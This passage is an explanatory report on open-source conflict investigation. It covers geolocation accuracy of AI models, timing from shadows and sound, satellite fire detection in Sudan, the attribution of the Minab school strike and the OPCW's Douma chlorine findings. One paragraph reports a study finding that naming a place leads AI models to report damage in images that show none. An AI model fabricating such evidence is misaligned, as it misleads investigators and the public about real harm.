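GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points per guess. Haas and colleagues inferred from recorded games that the score is roughly 5000·e^(−x/1492.7), where x is the error in kilometres. An error of 500 metres earns 4,998 points, and an error of 5 kilometres earns 4,983. Even Mythos Preview's median error of 37 kilometres would earn about 4,878, which is still close to the maximum.

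At Minab, a school and a military base stood side by side. A clip of a strike there, if located only to within 500 metres, could show a missile hitting either one. The same error could put the man with the fin beside the clinic or in the next neighbourhood. To tell which building a missile hit, investigators need to locate the clip to within tens of metres, and the geolocated video of the Minab strike was useful because it met that standard.

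Postma and Ramalho therefore added their own measure, the Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100. Cutting the error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres raises the score as much as cutting it from 500 kilometres to 50. No model came close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

The gap exists because recognising a region draws on general knowledge of vegetation, road markings and architecture, which models have in abundance, while finding the exact spot requires comparing a particular street with a map. Ji and colleagues gave an open model from the Qwen family tools for searching place names and viewing street and satellite maps, then tested it on recent street photos from Chinese cities. On the easier photos, the share placed within 500 metres of the true location rose from 4 to 33 per cent, but the share placed within 25 kilometres fell from 72 to 57 per cent. Before further training, then,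 the model found more exact locations with the map but also made more large errors. Further training and several parallel attempts raised the two figures to 45 and 82 per cent. On the harder photos, the full system still placed only 15 per cent within 500 metres.

The Paper had a better result, though from only ten photos and a single run. ChatGPT's median error was 390 metres, and six of its ten answers were within one kilometre. Gemini's median error was 259 kilometres, and it placed a Los Angeles street in Japan. Another tool in the test, Geo-Sleuth, works much as a human investigator does, collecting candidates from text and reverse-image searches and testing them against the sun's direction, the skyline and the camera's pose. It then compares the photo with satellite and street-level pictures and passes only the best few candidates to a language model. Its median error was 630 metres,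 slightly worse than ChatGPT's, but a person can check its steps.

War footage is harder to locate than the images in any of these test sets. Street View is sparse across much of Russia and Africa. Haas and colleagues found their model least certain in forests, indoors and in poor light, and many clips of airstrikes are dark. Shelling also destroys landmarks. Anthropic notes that its tests mostly concern people in large cities and do not show how well models would locate a spot on a thinly populated battlefield. For now, a model's coordinates are best treated as one more candidate area where the investigator can start matching landmarks by hand.

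### Shadows and sound

Once the place and date are known, a shadow can be used to work out the time. Suppose a lamp post in the fin video is 6 metres tall and casts a shadow 8 metres long on level ground. The tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is 6 divided by 8, so the angle is about 37 degrees. At 32 degrees north on 21 March, the sun is at that angle three hours before and three hours after solar noon, when it is highest. The direction of the shadow on the map shows whether it was morning or afternoon, and an online calculator converts solar time to local clock time.

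The error comes mainly from the lengths, which the investigator usually estimates from the satellite image or from objects of known size. If the shadow is really 7.5 or 8.5 metres long, the time shifts by nine or ten minutes. If the ground falls away from the post by two degrees, which is hard to notice in a video, the time shifts by another seven minutes. A wrong date causes a larger error, because the same shadow on 21 June would mean four hours from solar noon instead of three. A clip with a false date can therefore be an hour out and still look consistent. The method is much less precise close to noon, when the sun's height hardly changes.

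A shadow can show the time of day but gives little indication of the date. The man could have filmed the fin at nine o'clock on any morning that week. Investigators look for details in the picture that they can date, such as fresh rain that weather records confirm, or a fallen wall that was still standing in the previous day's satellite image. They also have to avoid circular reasoning. If they assumed the claimed time in order to find the street, they can't then use the street and the shadow to confirm that time.

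The explosion happened at night, so sound is more useful for locating it. Light from a blast arrives almost at once, while sound travels about 343 metres per second in air at 20 degrees Celsius. A gap of 7 seconds between flash and bang means the camera was about 2.4 kilometres away. In freezing air the distance would be 2.3 kilometres, and on a 35-degree evening nearly 2.5. Judging the gap by ear can easily be off by half a second, or 170 metres. Comparing the video frame by frame with the audio waveform reduces the error to a few tens of metres, provided the messaging app kept sound and picture in sync.

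The result is a distance without a direction, so on a map it forms a circle around the camera. Combined with the line of sight from the frame, it gives a rough position for the blast from a single clip. The gap also gives the time of the explosion. If the gap is seven seconds and a phone's clock reads 21:10:09 when the bang arrives, the explosion happened at 21:10:02. Doing this for each clip puts them on one timeline, which can show whether two residents filmed the same blast or two different ones. Analysts of the al-Ahli explosion also relied on sound and trajectories, and they still disagreed.

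### Damage from orbit

Satellite images help establish both place and time. If a roof is whole in one image and gone in the next, something destroyed it between the two dates. People still do much of this comparison by eye, but software can search far larger areas. Fires are useful to search for because they leave dark scars and often accompany airstrikes, shelling and looting.

*Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) describes such a system, built on Planet Labs images with 3-metre pixels. The software cuts the scene into tiles just under 100 metres across. A neural network compresses each tile into a short list of numbers describing its general appearance. The system then measures how much the list differs between the "before" and "after" images, and flags a large change as a possible fire. The network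 learned from images of floods, burn scars and other disasters elsewhere, so it needed no labelled examples from Sudan.

The researchers tested the system on five attacks from 2024, using tiles that analysts had checked against independent reports. Precision, the share of flagged tiles that were burnt or burning, ranged from 60 to 80 per cent. Recall, the share of affected tiles that the system caught, ranged from 64 to 83 per cent. The system did worst in the village of Jaranga and only slightly better in the city of El Fasher. False alarms came mainly from the remains of earlier fires and from debris that looked charred, and the missed fires were mostly smaller than a pixel.

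These figures are decent for a first look, but they come from places already known to have had fires. As with missile remnants and fake clips, the flags become less reliable as the target gets rarer. In El Fasher, 62 per cent of the flags were right. Assuming a tenth of the tiles there had burned, the same system would be right about only one flag in eight in a district where one tile in a hundred had burned. It is better suited to checking a report of a burning village, the use Atwal and colleagues intend, than to scanning a country for unreported fires.

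The dates of the images also limit how precisely a fire can be dated. For the villages of Jaranga, Muqrin and Sarafaya, the "before" image was taken on 1 March and the "after" image on 13 April, so a burn scar alone would place a fire only within those six weeks. Here active fires were visible on 13 April, which fixed the day. The system does not identify who started a fire, and its makers put that question outside the scope of their work.

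Asking a general-purpose model to look for damage adds another risk. According to *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026), naming a place in the request leads models to report damage in images that show none. It is safer to leave out the name and include some images of places known to be intact.

### Who can see the images, and when

All of this depends on getting the images. Under good conditions, the Sudan system delivers its output 24 to 30 hours after the satellite passes, and 18 to 20 of those hours are spent waiting for Planet's data. Cloud can stretch the delay to days. Images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites are free but less sharp, and are often taken 5 to 10 days apart.

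Governments and companies also hold images back. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found a previously unannounced delay: since 28 March 2026, Sentinel images of all of Gaza, parts of the West Bank and Israel, and the eastern Mediterranean have reached the public 24 hours late. The delay covers both optical images from Sentinel-2 and images from Sentinel-1, whose radar works through cloud and at night. An EU spokesperson told Bellingcat that the delay was unrelated to events in Gaza and was meant to reduce threats from the wider war, including Iranian attacks.

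A day's delay leaves evidence intact but makes it unavailable during the hours when governments are trading accusations. After Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron in October 2026, a satellite photographed the city on the 26th, but images of its western half came out only on the 27th.

Commercial images are not a reliable substitute, because Planet Labs restricted its pictures of the Middle East that same March. Parties to a war can also influence what outsiders see. In July 2026 the EU ordered a 24-hour delay on images of the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, which was then bombing Iran. Two weeks later the EU removed the decision from the public record, but the delay stayed in force.

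## Identifying the weapon and who fired it: the Minab school strike

Once the editor knows where and when an explosion wrecked the clinic, an investigator still has to work out what exploded, using the bent fin, the crater, the damage to the building and, with luck, a few frames of the weapon in the air. Identifying the force that fired it takes a separate argument about who owns the weapon. The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a good case for studying that argument because the evidence arrived one piece at a time, when the governments involved had already committed to their stories.

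### Reading debris, craters and silhouettes

A warhead shreds the thin metal skin around it, but dense parts further away, such as the engine, the small motors that move the fins, and circuit boards in solid casings, often survive. An investigator compares the shape, bolt holes and connectors of a surviving part with photographs of parts from known weapons. Markings can narrow the search, and American military parts often carry a manufacturer code, a stock number and a serial number.

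Markings can also mislead, because they identify who made the part. Investigators have found American microchips in Russian missiles and Iranian drones. A fragment with an American company's name on it is therefore weak evidence of an American missile until someone shows where in the missile that part belongs.

Reference collections make it possible to identify a weapon from its fragments. The Open Source Munitions Portal, a joint project of Airwars and the consultancy Armament Research Services, publishes verified photographs of remnants in collections, including one on the munitions the United States used in Yemen in 2025. A match is reliable only if the reference photograph is labelled correctly, so two newsrooms that match a fragment to the same mislabelled picture will make the same mistake. Fragments can't be matched to a weapon whose remnants nobody has photographed.

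Investigators can use a crater to tell a mortar shell from a large bomb, but seldom to tell one large bomb from another. A crater's width grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's mass, so doubling the explosive widens the crater by only 26 per cent, and a change from sand to clay can easily have a larger effect. Damage to buildings can be more informative. A small round hole in a roof, above rooms wrecked from the inside, indicates a weapon with a delayed fuse that went through the roof before exploding.

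Footage of a weapon in flight shows its outline. The Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, is about 5.6 metres long, with two straight, narrow wings halfway along its body. Several Iranian cruise missiles look broadly similar, but their engines are outside the body, while the Tomahawk's is inside. Only a fairly close camera can capture that difference. A phone filming from 500 metres away records the missile as a streak about 20 pixels long. At 240 metres per second, the missile also moves eight metres between frames, more than its own length, so even a good clip may contain only a handful of useful frames.

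### Detectors trained on replicas

Investigators have to find a fragment before they can compare it with a catalogue, and the fragment may appear in only one of thousands of clips. An object detector, a classifier that also marks the object's location in the picture, can do this search, but there are too few labelled photographs of most weapons to train one.

Forensic Architecture ran into this problem in 2019, when it could find fewer than a hundred images online of the Triple-Chaser, an American tear-gas grenade. It built a 3D model of the grenade and trained the software on computer-generated pictures of it against many backgrounds. VFRAME, a project of the artist and researcher Adam Harvey, uses the same approach for cluster submunitions, the small bombs that a cluster weapon scatters. Harvey also 3D-prints replicas and photographs them outdoors, which gives him realistic pictures without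 sending anyone near live explosives.

Precision and recall measured on replicas should be read with some care because the replicas are whole and the researchers know where they put them. Precision also drops when the target is as rare as it is in a real archive.

Both projects chose objects that tend to stay in one piece. A tear-gas grenade doesn't blow itself apart, and many submunitions fail to explode. A cruise missile with a warhead of about 450 kilograms breaks into pieces when it detonates. Software can add rust, dents and mud to a rendered missile, but every explosion breaks a missile differently, and nobody has a model of all the possible pieces. For a rare weapon, the developers may not have enough real photographs to measure how often the detector misses it. The parts that identified the missile at Minab were a motor component and a circuit board, and a detector trained on the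 outline of a whole Tomahawk could not have recognised either.

### Minab in the first two weeks

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, about 26 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz, called parents to collect their children. According to Airwars (2026), many parents who lost children said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike.

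Human Rights Watch established that a satellite image shows the school intact at 10:23 and that the first video of the aftermath was online by 11:47. Accounts differ on when the strike happened. Local media quoted officials who put it at about 10:45, while Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher injured in the schoolyard, put the first missile at around 11:16.

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. The Israeli military told Human Rights Watch on 3 March that, after an initial examination, it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. The next day the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said only that his department was investigating. At the same briefing General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described American naval forces operating along Iran's south-eastern coast and pointed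 to a part of the map that included Minab.

Outside investigators had to work remotely. Iran had cut internet traffic by 98 per cent, and foreign journalists needed official approval to leave Tehran, as AFP noted in *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026). Human Rights Watch relied mainly on satellite images and on 14 videos and photographs from the scene. It found that explosives had detonated in at least eight places across the compound. Five buildings, including the school, had damage consistent with a munition that came through the roof and then exploded. The small, round entry holes in so many separate buildings indicated accurate guided weapons, and Human Rights Watch ruled out stray ones. It asked both the United States and Israel to assess their responsibility, and was right not to choose between them on the evidence available in the first week of March.

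On 7 March, President Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran" but offered no evidence, according to ProPublica. Hegseth, standing next to him, said the matter was under investigation.

The next day, Bellingcat authenticated a new video that Iran's Mehr news agency had released, filmed from a construction site opposite the base. It shows a missile coming down on the compound at a very steep angle. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the arms control specialist John Gilbert told *Time* that the footage "conclusively shows a Tomahawk cruise missile". But the missile hit another building in the compound, and no one has claimed that the clip shows the strike on the school.

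Iranian state media then published photographs of missile parts. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* describes how *The New York Times* matched a circuit board and a component made by the American company Globe Motors to Tomahawk remnants photographed in Yemen. The serial numbers also fitted the way the US Department of Defense labels parts. The newspaper said it could not confirm where the parts had come from.

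On 11 March the *Times* reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible, as Human Rights Watch recounted in *Iran* (2026). An unnamed US official told NPR much the same and said that a formal investigation would follow, according to Michigan Public (2026). The strike reportedly happened because US Central Command fired on coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as part of the base.

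Satellite images had shown the change for a decade. Human Rights Watch found that the school was walled off from the rest of the base and given a separate street entrance in 2016, and that two watchtowers were removed. A play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017, according to a *Washington Post* analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Two hits on the school

Working out how many missiles had hit the school took longer. Zakeri recalled a second missile less than a minute after the first. Sinaiee (2026) reported in *The day the Iran war reached a school in Minab* that surveillance footage released at the end of March appears to show repeated strikes on the building. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry counted three missiles.

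In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that two missiles had hit the school a short time apart. According to YAC News, the mission found that the first hit the lower floor and the second hit the floor above after children had gone up there. It also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile that missed the base next door. Two stray missiles would be very unlikely to hit the same building within about a minute.

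A missile can hit the building its operators aimed at even if they mistakenly believe that the building is a barracks. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but it did not claim that anyone had set out to kill schoolchildren. It said that the failure to update the database went beyond mere negligence.

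Counts of the strikes on the whole compound still vary. The mission counted seven detonation points including the school, Human Rights Watch counted at least eight, and Amnesty International (2026) counted the school plus 12 other structures. Some of the difference probably comes from what each group counted, since one missile can bring down two neighbouring buildings, and a burnt building may have caught fire from the one beside it.

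### The official position

The United States has come close to admitting the strike several times. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Airwars reports a slightly weaker statement, that the attack correlated with US strikes on the Guard's base. Cooper also denied that American munitions had any connection with 38 of the 39 damaged schools and health facilities on a *New York Times* list. Airwars notes that the exception was the Minab school.

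Trump's position moved back and forth. By June he was saying that mistakes happen in war and that nobody had done it on purpose. But later that month, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), he said "I don't think it was us" and added that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report. When an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

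Investigators sent their findings on Minab to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by the California station KEYT. In July, members of Congress demanded the release of those findings. After the UN mission reported in September, the State Department dismissed the mission's findings as not credible, and the White House insisted that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

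In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections (summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). By early December there was no sign that the report had been published, and the United States had not formally accepted responsibility. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, was still blaming both the United States and Israel on 27 November, according to *‘We will never forget’* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Israel was fighting in the same war, but no public evidence indicates that it fired at the school.

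### How many died

Nobody outside Iran could count the dead directly, and the Iranian figures changed as rescuers worked and as forensic staff identified remains.

| Date in 2026 | Reported dead | Who gave the figure | Where recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 40, then 51 pupils | State broadcaster, then Minab's governor | Airwars |
| 1 March | 149 pupils | Education ministry | Airwars |
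| 4 March | 168 | State media | Human Rights Watch |
| 9 April | 156, including 120 pupils | Minab's prosecutor | Airwars |
| 8 October | At least 157, including 123 children | Airwars' own count by name | Airwars |

Some reported death tolls contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced on 3 March that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, 66 boys and 54 girls, but those two figures add up to 120. CNN's July report gave 168 children and 14 adults, which matches no other count and appears to confuse the total death toll of 168 with the number of children. Airwars' page still lists an older minimum of 152, which excluded deaths that no independent source had confirmed.

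The prosecutor's toll of 156, which includes an unborn child, is probably the most credible official figure. It lowered the earlier count of 168, and a government trying to draw attention to the deaths had no obvious reason to do that. Iran's footballers still wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup in June, and news agencies were still quoting 168 in September. The uncertainty about the toll doesn't affect the question of who fired, which depends on evidence about the missiles.

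### The argument from possession

By mid-March, the public case against the United States depended on three premises: that a Tomahawk hit the compound beside the school, that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, and that whoever attacked the compound also hit the school in the same operation. If all three are true, the United States hit the school.

Until 8 March the first premise had no public support. Anyone who confidently named the United States before then was mostly guessing which of two allies had been covering that stretch of coast, though Caine's map made the guess reasonable. Trump's rival explanation was much less plausible, because it required Iran to have hit its own naval base at eight or more points with accurate guided weapons. His statement was a confident misattribution, and Human Rights Watch's satellite analysis gave strong grounds for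 doubting it before the video appeared.

The video strongly supported the first premise, but it came out eight days after the strike, so an investigator had to establish when it was filmed as well as where. Satellite images show the compound's buildings intact at 10:23 on 28 February and the impact sites on 2 March. A missile filmed hitting one of those buildings must have landed after the first image and before the second.

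That left the third premise as the weakest, since the filmed missile hit a different building. Two days is long enough for two raids, and Israel could in principle have bombed the school while American missiles hit the base. The best public evidence against this was a clip filmed beside the school just after the strike, which shows smoke rising at once from the school and two other places in the compound. This favours a single operation, though it doesn't rule out a joint one.

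If an editor on 8 March had given the three premises probabilities of 95, 99 and 90 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones were true, the probability that all three were true would be about 85 per cent. This is a minimum for the conclusion, because the United States could have hit the school even if one premise were false, for example with a different weapon. It is still lower than any of the three individual probabilities, and "the video shows a Tomahawk, so America did it" omits this uncertainty.

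The second premise was well supported throughout, for reasons that don't apply to most weapons. Britain and Australia also have Tomahawks, so the premise depends on who was taking part in the strikes. A soldier can fire a captured anti-tank missile after reading the manual, but a Tomahawk needs a launcher, usually on a warship or submarine, and a flight plan loaded before launch, so a captured wreck would be of no use to Iran. In the clinic case, where both armies might own the missile, the possession argument doesn't help the editor determine who fired it.

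The photographs of remnants added less than they seemed to, because they supported the first premise, which was already strong. They would have supported the third premise if someone had shown that the parts came from the school, but nobody outside Iran could do that. Like the video, they reached the public through Iranian media, and Iran's government wanted the United States to be blamed. Remnants can be planted, so investigators need a documented place of recovery before they rely on them.

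The reported American finding of 11 March strengthened the third premise, because officials with access to the targeting records knew which buildings they had aimed at. Governments rarely invent evidence that their own forces killed children, so such an admission deserves a lot of weight even from unnamed officials. The sources' anonymity was then the weakest point in the attribution. Cooper's remark in May reduced that problem, and in September the UN mission reported that specialist organisations had confirmed the munition was a Tomahawk. By then, the main open question was how the school had become a target.

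### Did an AI choose the target?

Many people immediately blamed AI for the targeting. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about how much the military had used AI in the strikes. Whether AI chose the target is a separate question from who fired the missile, and it needs its own evidence. The fragments can't settle it, because a Tomahawk leaves the same debris whether a person or an AI system picked its coordinates.

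Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who denied that AI was to blame, and concludes that the early speculation was wrong. The reported cause, an outdated database entry, fits that denial because that kind of error predates AI. An official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the information did not reach the people who developed targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts think that more automation would help, for example by checking target lists against Google Maps.

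There is also evidence that software played a part. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System throughout the war. The system combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed ways to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Such a system could speed up a strike on an outdated target even if it had not selected that target.

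In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, reported that investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Erfan's (2026) summary of the report lists all four causes, but its headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI.

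Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's can both be right. "Overreliance" describes how people used an AI system, which according to Erfan's summary did work that had taken human analysts hours. If both accounts are right, the software didn't put the school on the target list, but staff who trusted it were less likely to notice that the entry was wrong. Hegseth's cuts to the office that updated the Pentagon's lists of protected sites would also have made the error harder to catch, with or without AI. None of this reporting establishes that software nominated the school by itself, so "an AI chose the target" goes beyond the evidence.

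The records that could settle the matter would show which system or person proposed the coordinates, what the reviewer saw on screen, and how long the review took. It is not certain that anyone has examined them properly. According to Crust News, CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, and quoted an official who said Central Command had "blocked anyone from looking into it".

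## Attributing a chemical attack: Douma and the OPCW

At Minab the missile left a motor part and a circuit board, and only one party to the war was known to own that kind of missile. A chlorine attack offers investigators neither advantage. The gas reacts with most of what it touches and is gone within hours. Factories make about 65 million tonnes of it a year for purifying water, bleaching paper and making plastics, so almost anyone can get a cylinder. It causes coughing, choking and foam at the mouth, but other things can cause the same symptoms. One of the suspects may also capture the site and then decide when inspectors can visit.

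Investigators of a suspected chemical attack first have to establish that someone used a chemical as a weapon, because gas, unlike a bomb, can kill people in a room without visibly changing it. In the early 1980s, the United States mistook what were mostly bee droppings for a Soviet toxin. Confirming that a chemical was used doesn't establish who used it. The UN team that confirmed the use of sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus, in 2013 had no mandate to name the attacker, and the dispute over who fired the rockets went on for years.

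### Two teams and a disputed mandate

The OPCW also divides the work between two teams. The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) establishes whether anyone used a chemical weapon in Syria. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which produced the findings on Ltamenah and Kafr Zeita, tries to establish who was responsible, but only in cases where the FFM has found use or likely use. An earlier body, run jointly with the UN, investigated who was responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to have the organisation identify perpetrators itself.

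Russia regards that vote as unlawful. According to the IIT's report on Douma (OPCW, 2023), the OPCW asked Russia in January 2022 for concrete information about the attack. Russia replied that the member states had exceeded their legal powers, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to cooperate did not apply. It sent no evidence. The IIT cites the article of the convention that makes the member states responsible for overseeing the treaty and reviewing compliance. It adds that it neither convicts people nor formally declares a state in breach.

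Someone who accepts Russia's legal argument about the IIT's mandate can still weigh the IIT's evidence, because the argument has no bearing on what a piece of concrete contains. But the objection did affect how much evidence was available, since Syria did not answer any of the IIT's requests. Santiago Oñate, who led the IIT, told members of the Security Council that the team drew no inference from that silence (Oñate, 2023, *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*).

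### Douma in April 2018

Douma, about 10 kilometres north-east of Damascus, was the last town in eastern Ghouta that the armed opposition still held. Government forces had besieged the area for five years. Talks between Russia and Jaysh al-Islam, the group that controlled the town, broke down on 6 April 2018, and heavy bombing resumed. On the evening of 7 April, reports of a gas attack on two apartment buildings spread on social media.

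Inspectors later called the buildings Location 2 and Location 4. At Location 2, a yellow gas cylinder lay on a rooftop balcony with its nose in a hole in the floor. In the building below, 43 people had died: 7 men, 17 women and 19 children. At Location 4, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in an empty top-floor flat with a hole in its ceiling. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria on 14 April, a week before inspectors entered either building.

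The FFM reached Location 2 on 21 April and Location 4 on 25 April, when Russian military police were guarding both. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained "reactive chlorine", a category that includes both household bleach and chlorine gas, and the FFM thought it was likely the gas. The FFM also considered it "possible" that the two cylinders were the source. It made no finding that anyone had used a nerve agent. This careful wording left room for Syria and Russia's preferred explanation, that armed groups and the White Helmets, a civilian rescue organisation, had staged the scene.

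### The dissent inside the OPCW

In May 2019 an internal OPCW "Engineering Assessment" of the two cylinders leaked. Ian Henderson, an engineer on the organisation's staff, had concluded in it that both had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Later that year, emails and drafts from a second inspector, who had worked on the Douma investigation, also became public. He complained that managers had removed doubts from an early draft, including that toxicologists had found the victims' symptoms hard to reconcile with chlorine, and that the traces of chlorinated compounds were too faint and too common to support the conclusion.

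The OPCW investigated the leak. In February 2020 its director-general, Fernando Arias, announced that both men had breached confidentiality and that neither had seen all the evidence. He said Henderson had not been a member of the FFM, a claim Henderson's supporters dispute, and that the second inspector had left before most of the analysis was done. Arias stood by the FFM's report.

This showed who had broken the rules, but not whether Henderson's calculations were right. An organisation defending its own report was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted it. Henderson had given his assessment to the IIT, which had to consider it on its merits.

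### Three ways to stage a gas attack

In January 2023, the IIT reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force Mi-8/17 helicopter, flying from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40 on 7 April. The Tiger Forces also feature in the Kafr Zeita finding. The IIT had statements from 66 witnesses, data from 70 samples and more than 19,000 files. It commissioned drop trials with replica cylinders, obtained two independent models of how the gas spread, and had an expert simulate almost 80,000 trajectories.

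Those totals can make the evidence seem stronger than it is, because 80,000 runs of one model are not 80,000 pieces of evidence. It matters more whether each piece of work could have shown the conclusion to be wrong. "Staging" covers at least three stories, and evidence that rules out one may not count against another. In the first, nobody released any gas, and someone doused the rooms with bleach beside empty cylinders. In the second, the victims died elsewhere. In the third, the chlorine was real, but people on the ground brought the cylinders to the buildings.

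### Gas or bleach

The best evidence against bleach comes from chlorinated phenols. Phenol is a ring-shaped molecule, and materials such as concrete and wood contain related compounds. Up to five chlorine atoms can attach to the ring, and each one makes the next harder to add. Bleach can add up to three, which produces trichlorophenol. Adding a fourth, which produces tetrachlorophenol, requires a much more reactive agent, and the IIT's chemist concluded that this meant chlorine gas in very high concentration.

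Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room directly under the cylinder at Location 2, and trichlorophenol in concrete from the edge of the hole. Samples from across the street from the entrance contained only phenols with one or two chlorine atoms, and a control sample taken 20 metres west of the entrance contained no reportable amount of any of these compounds. This gradient rules out general contamination of the neighbourhood with chlorinated phenols. A forger could still have produced it by placing bleach of different strengths in the right spots, but would have had to guess where inspectors would take samples. With so few sampling points, the gradient is only suggestive on its own.

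Tetrachlorophenol can also come from an innocent source, since it makes up 5 to 10 per cent of the pesticides used to preserve outdoor timber that are based on pentachlorophenol, the phenol with all five chlorine atoms. If a pesticide had left the traces, the laboratories should have found roughly ten to twenty times as much pentachlorophenol beside them, but they found none. No known process in a house removes pentachlorophenol and leaves tetrachlorophenol behind. The tetrachlorophenol evidence therefore excludes pesticide very firmly. It excludes bleach a little less firmly, because the OPCW relies there on the lack of any documented case of bleach adding the fourth chlorine atom.

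The concrete sample from Location 2 that contained tetrachlorophenol has a weak point in its chain of custody. A third party, rather than the FFM, collected it on 8 April 2018, and a laboratory first received it on 24 July. The IIT says it could reconstruct who held the sample in between. The evidence of tetrachlorophenol does not depend on this sample alone, because FFM inspectors themselves collected a pillow cover and paint chips at Location 4 that also contained it.

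The most telling result came from wood samples. Chlorine gas turns some of the pinene in conifer timber into bornyl chloride and also produces trichlorophenol from the wood itself. Laboratories found both compounds in the support of a water tank in the basement of Location 2 and in the bed at Location 4. According to the IIT's chemist, chlorine gas is the only chemical that produces both by itself. To fake this result, someone would have had to apply either hydrochloric acid or bleach, wait, rinse the wood thoroughly and then apply the other, at two addresses during a bombardment. They would also have had to know that the two compounds together indicate chlorine gas, which chemists learned only from the Douma investigation. Because the finding was new, however, there was little independent literature to check it against.

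One laboratory therefore exposed pieces of the wood to concentrated chlorine again. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in some pieces and a hundredfold in others. A small rise indicates heavy earlier exposure, which had already used up much of the raw material for trichlorophenol. The heavily exposed pieces came from floor height, both under the cylinder and in the basement, and the lightly exposed ones from about two metres up. Chlorine gas is 2.5 times as heavy as air, so it should collect near the floor. Spilt bleach also ends up on the floor, however, so the height pattern is weak evidence of chlorine gas without the bornyl chloride.

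The last chemical test was on a copper wire that hung from the ceiling under the cylinder. The FFM had collected the wire but never analysed it, and the IIT sent it to a forensic laboratory. Its green crust matched copper exposed to chlorine gas, and didn't match natural or salt corrosion. A forger would have had to reach the ceiling and know how to produce the right crust. But someone lit a fire in that room after the cylinder arrived, reportedly to clear the gas, and burning PVC gives off hydrogen chloride, which also corrodes copper. The IIT reports no comparison with copper exposed to hydrogen chloride, which makes this the least convincing of these tests.

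A video of the cylinder at Location 2 may be stronger evidence than the wire. It was filmed about an hour after the attack, and the IIT verified its metadata. In the video, the end of the cylinder poking through the ceiling is white, but in photographs from the next day it is yellow. The white is probably frost, even though the air was above 20 degrees that evening, because liquefied gas cools its container sharply as it escapes. An empty cylinder wouldn't have frosted. At Location 4, the cylinder was free of corrosion on 9 April and badly corroded by 25 April, which fits a slow leak but not a cylinder that was already rusty when someone carried it in.

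This also addresses part of the second inspector's complaint. He was right that finding "chlorinated organics" in general proves very little. The IIT's argument depends on which compounds appeared, which were missing and where. But its chemistry chapter ranks exposure without giving concentrations, so outsiders can't judge how close each trace was to the limit of detection.

The suspects, Russia and Syria, have largely stopped defending the bleach explanation. In May 2019 Russia wrote that it did not contest that the cylinders might have contained chlorine gas, and in 2021 Syria called them "two chlorine cylinders". But every chemical result so far would be the same if someone had carried full cylinders into the buildings and opened them there.

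### Where the victims died

The IIT gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who had never worked on the case. The toxicologist concluded that the accounts fitted a rapid release of a high dose of chlorine. Blood samples showed no sign of any other agent. The OPCW concedes that no single symptom is exclusive to chlorine. It attributes the victims' contorted limbs and incontinence, which had suggested a nerve agent, to seizures from lack of oxygen. This doesn't explain the constricted pupils that the team also noted. Doctors usually associate those with nerve agents, although pupil size can change after death. The constricted pupils are the most reasonable remaining medical objection to the chlorine finding, and the blood results are the best answer to it.

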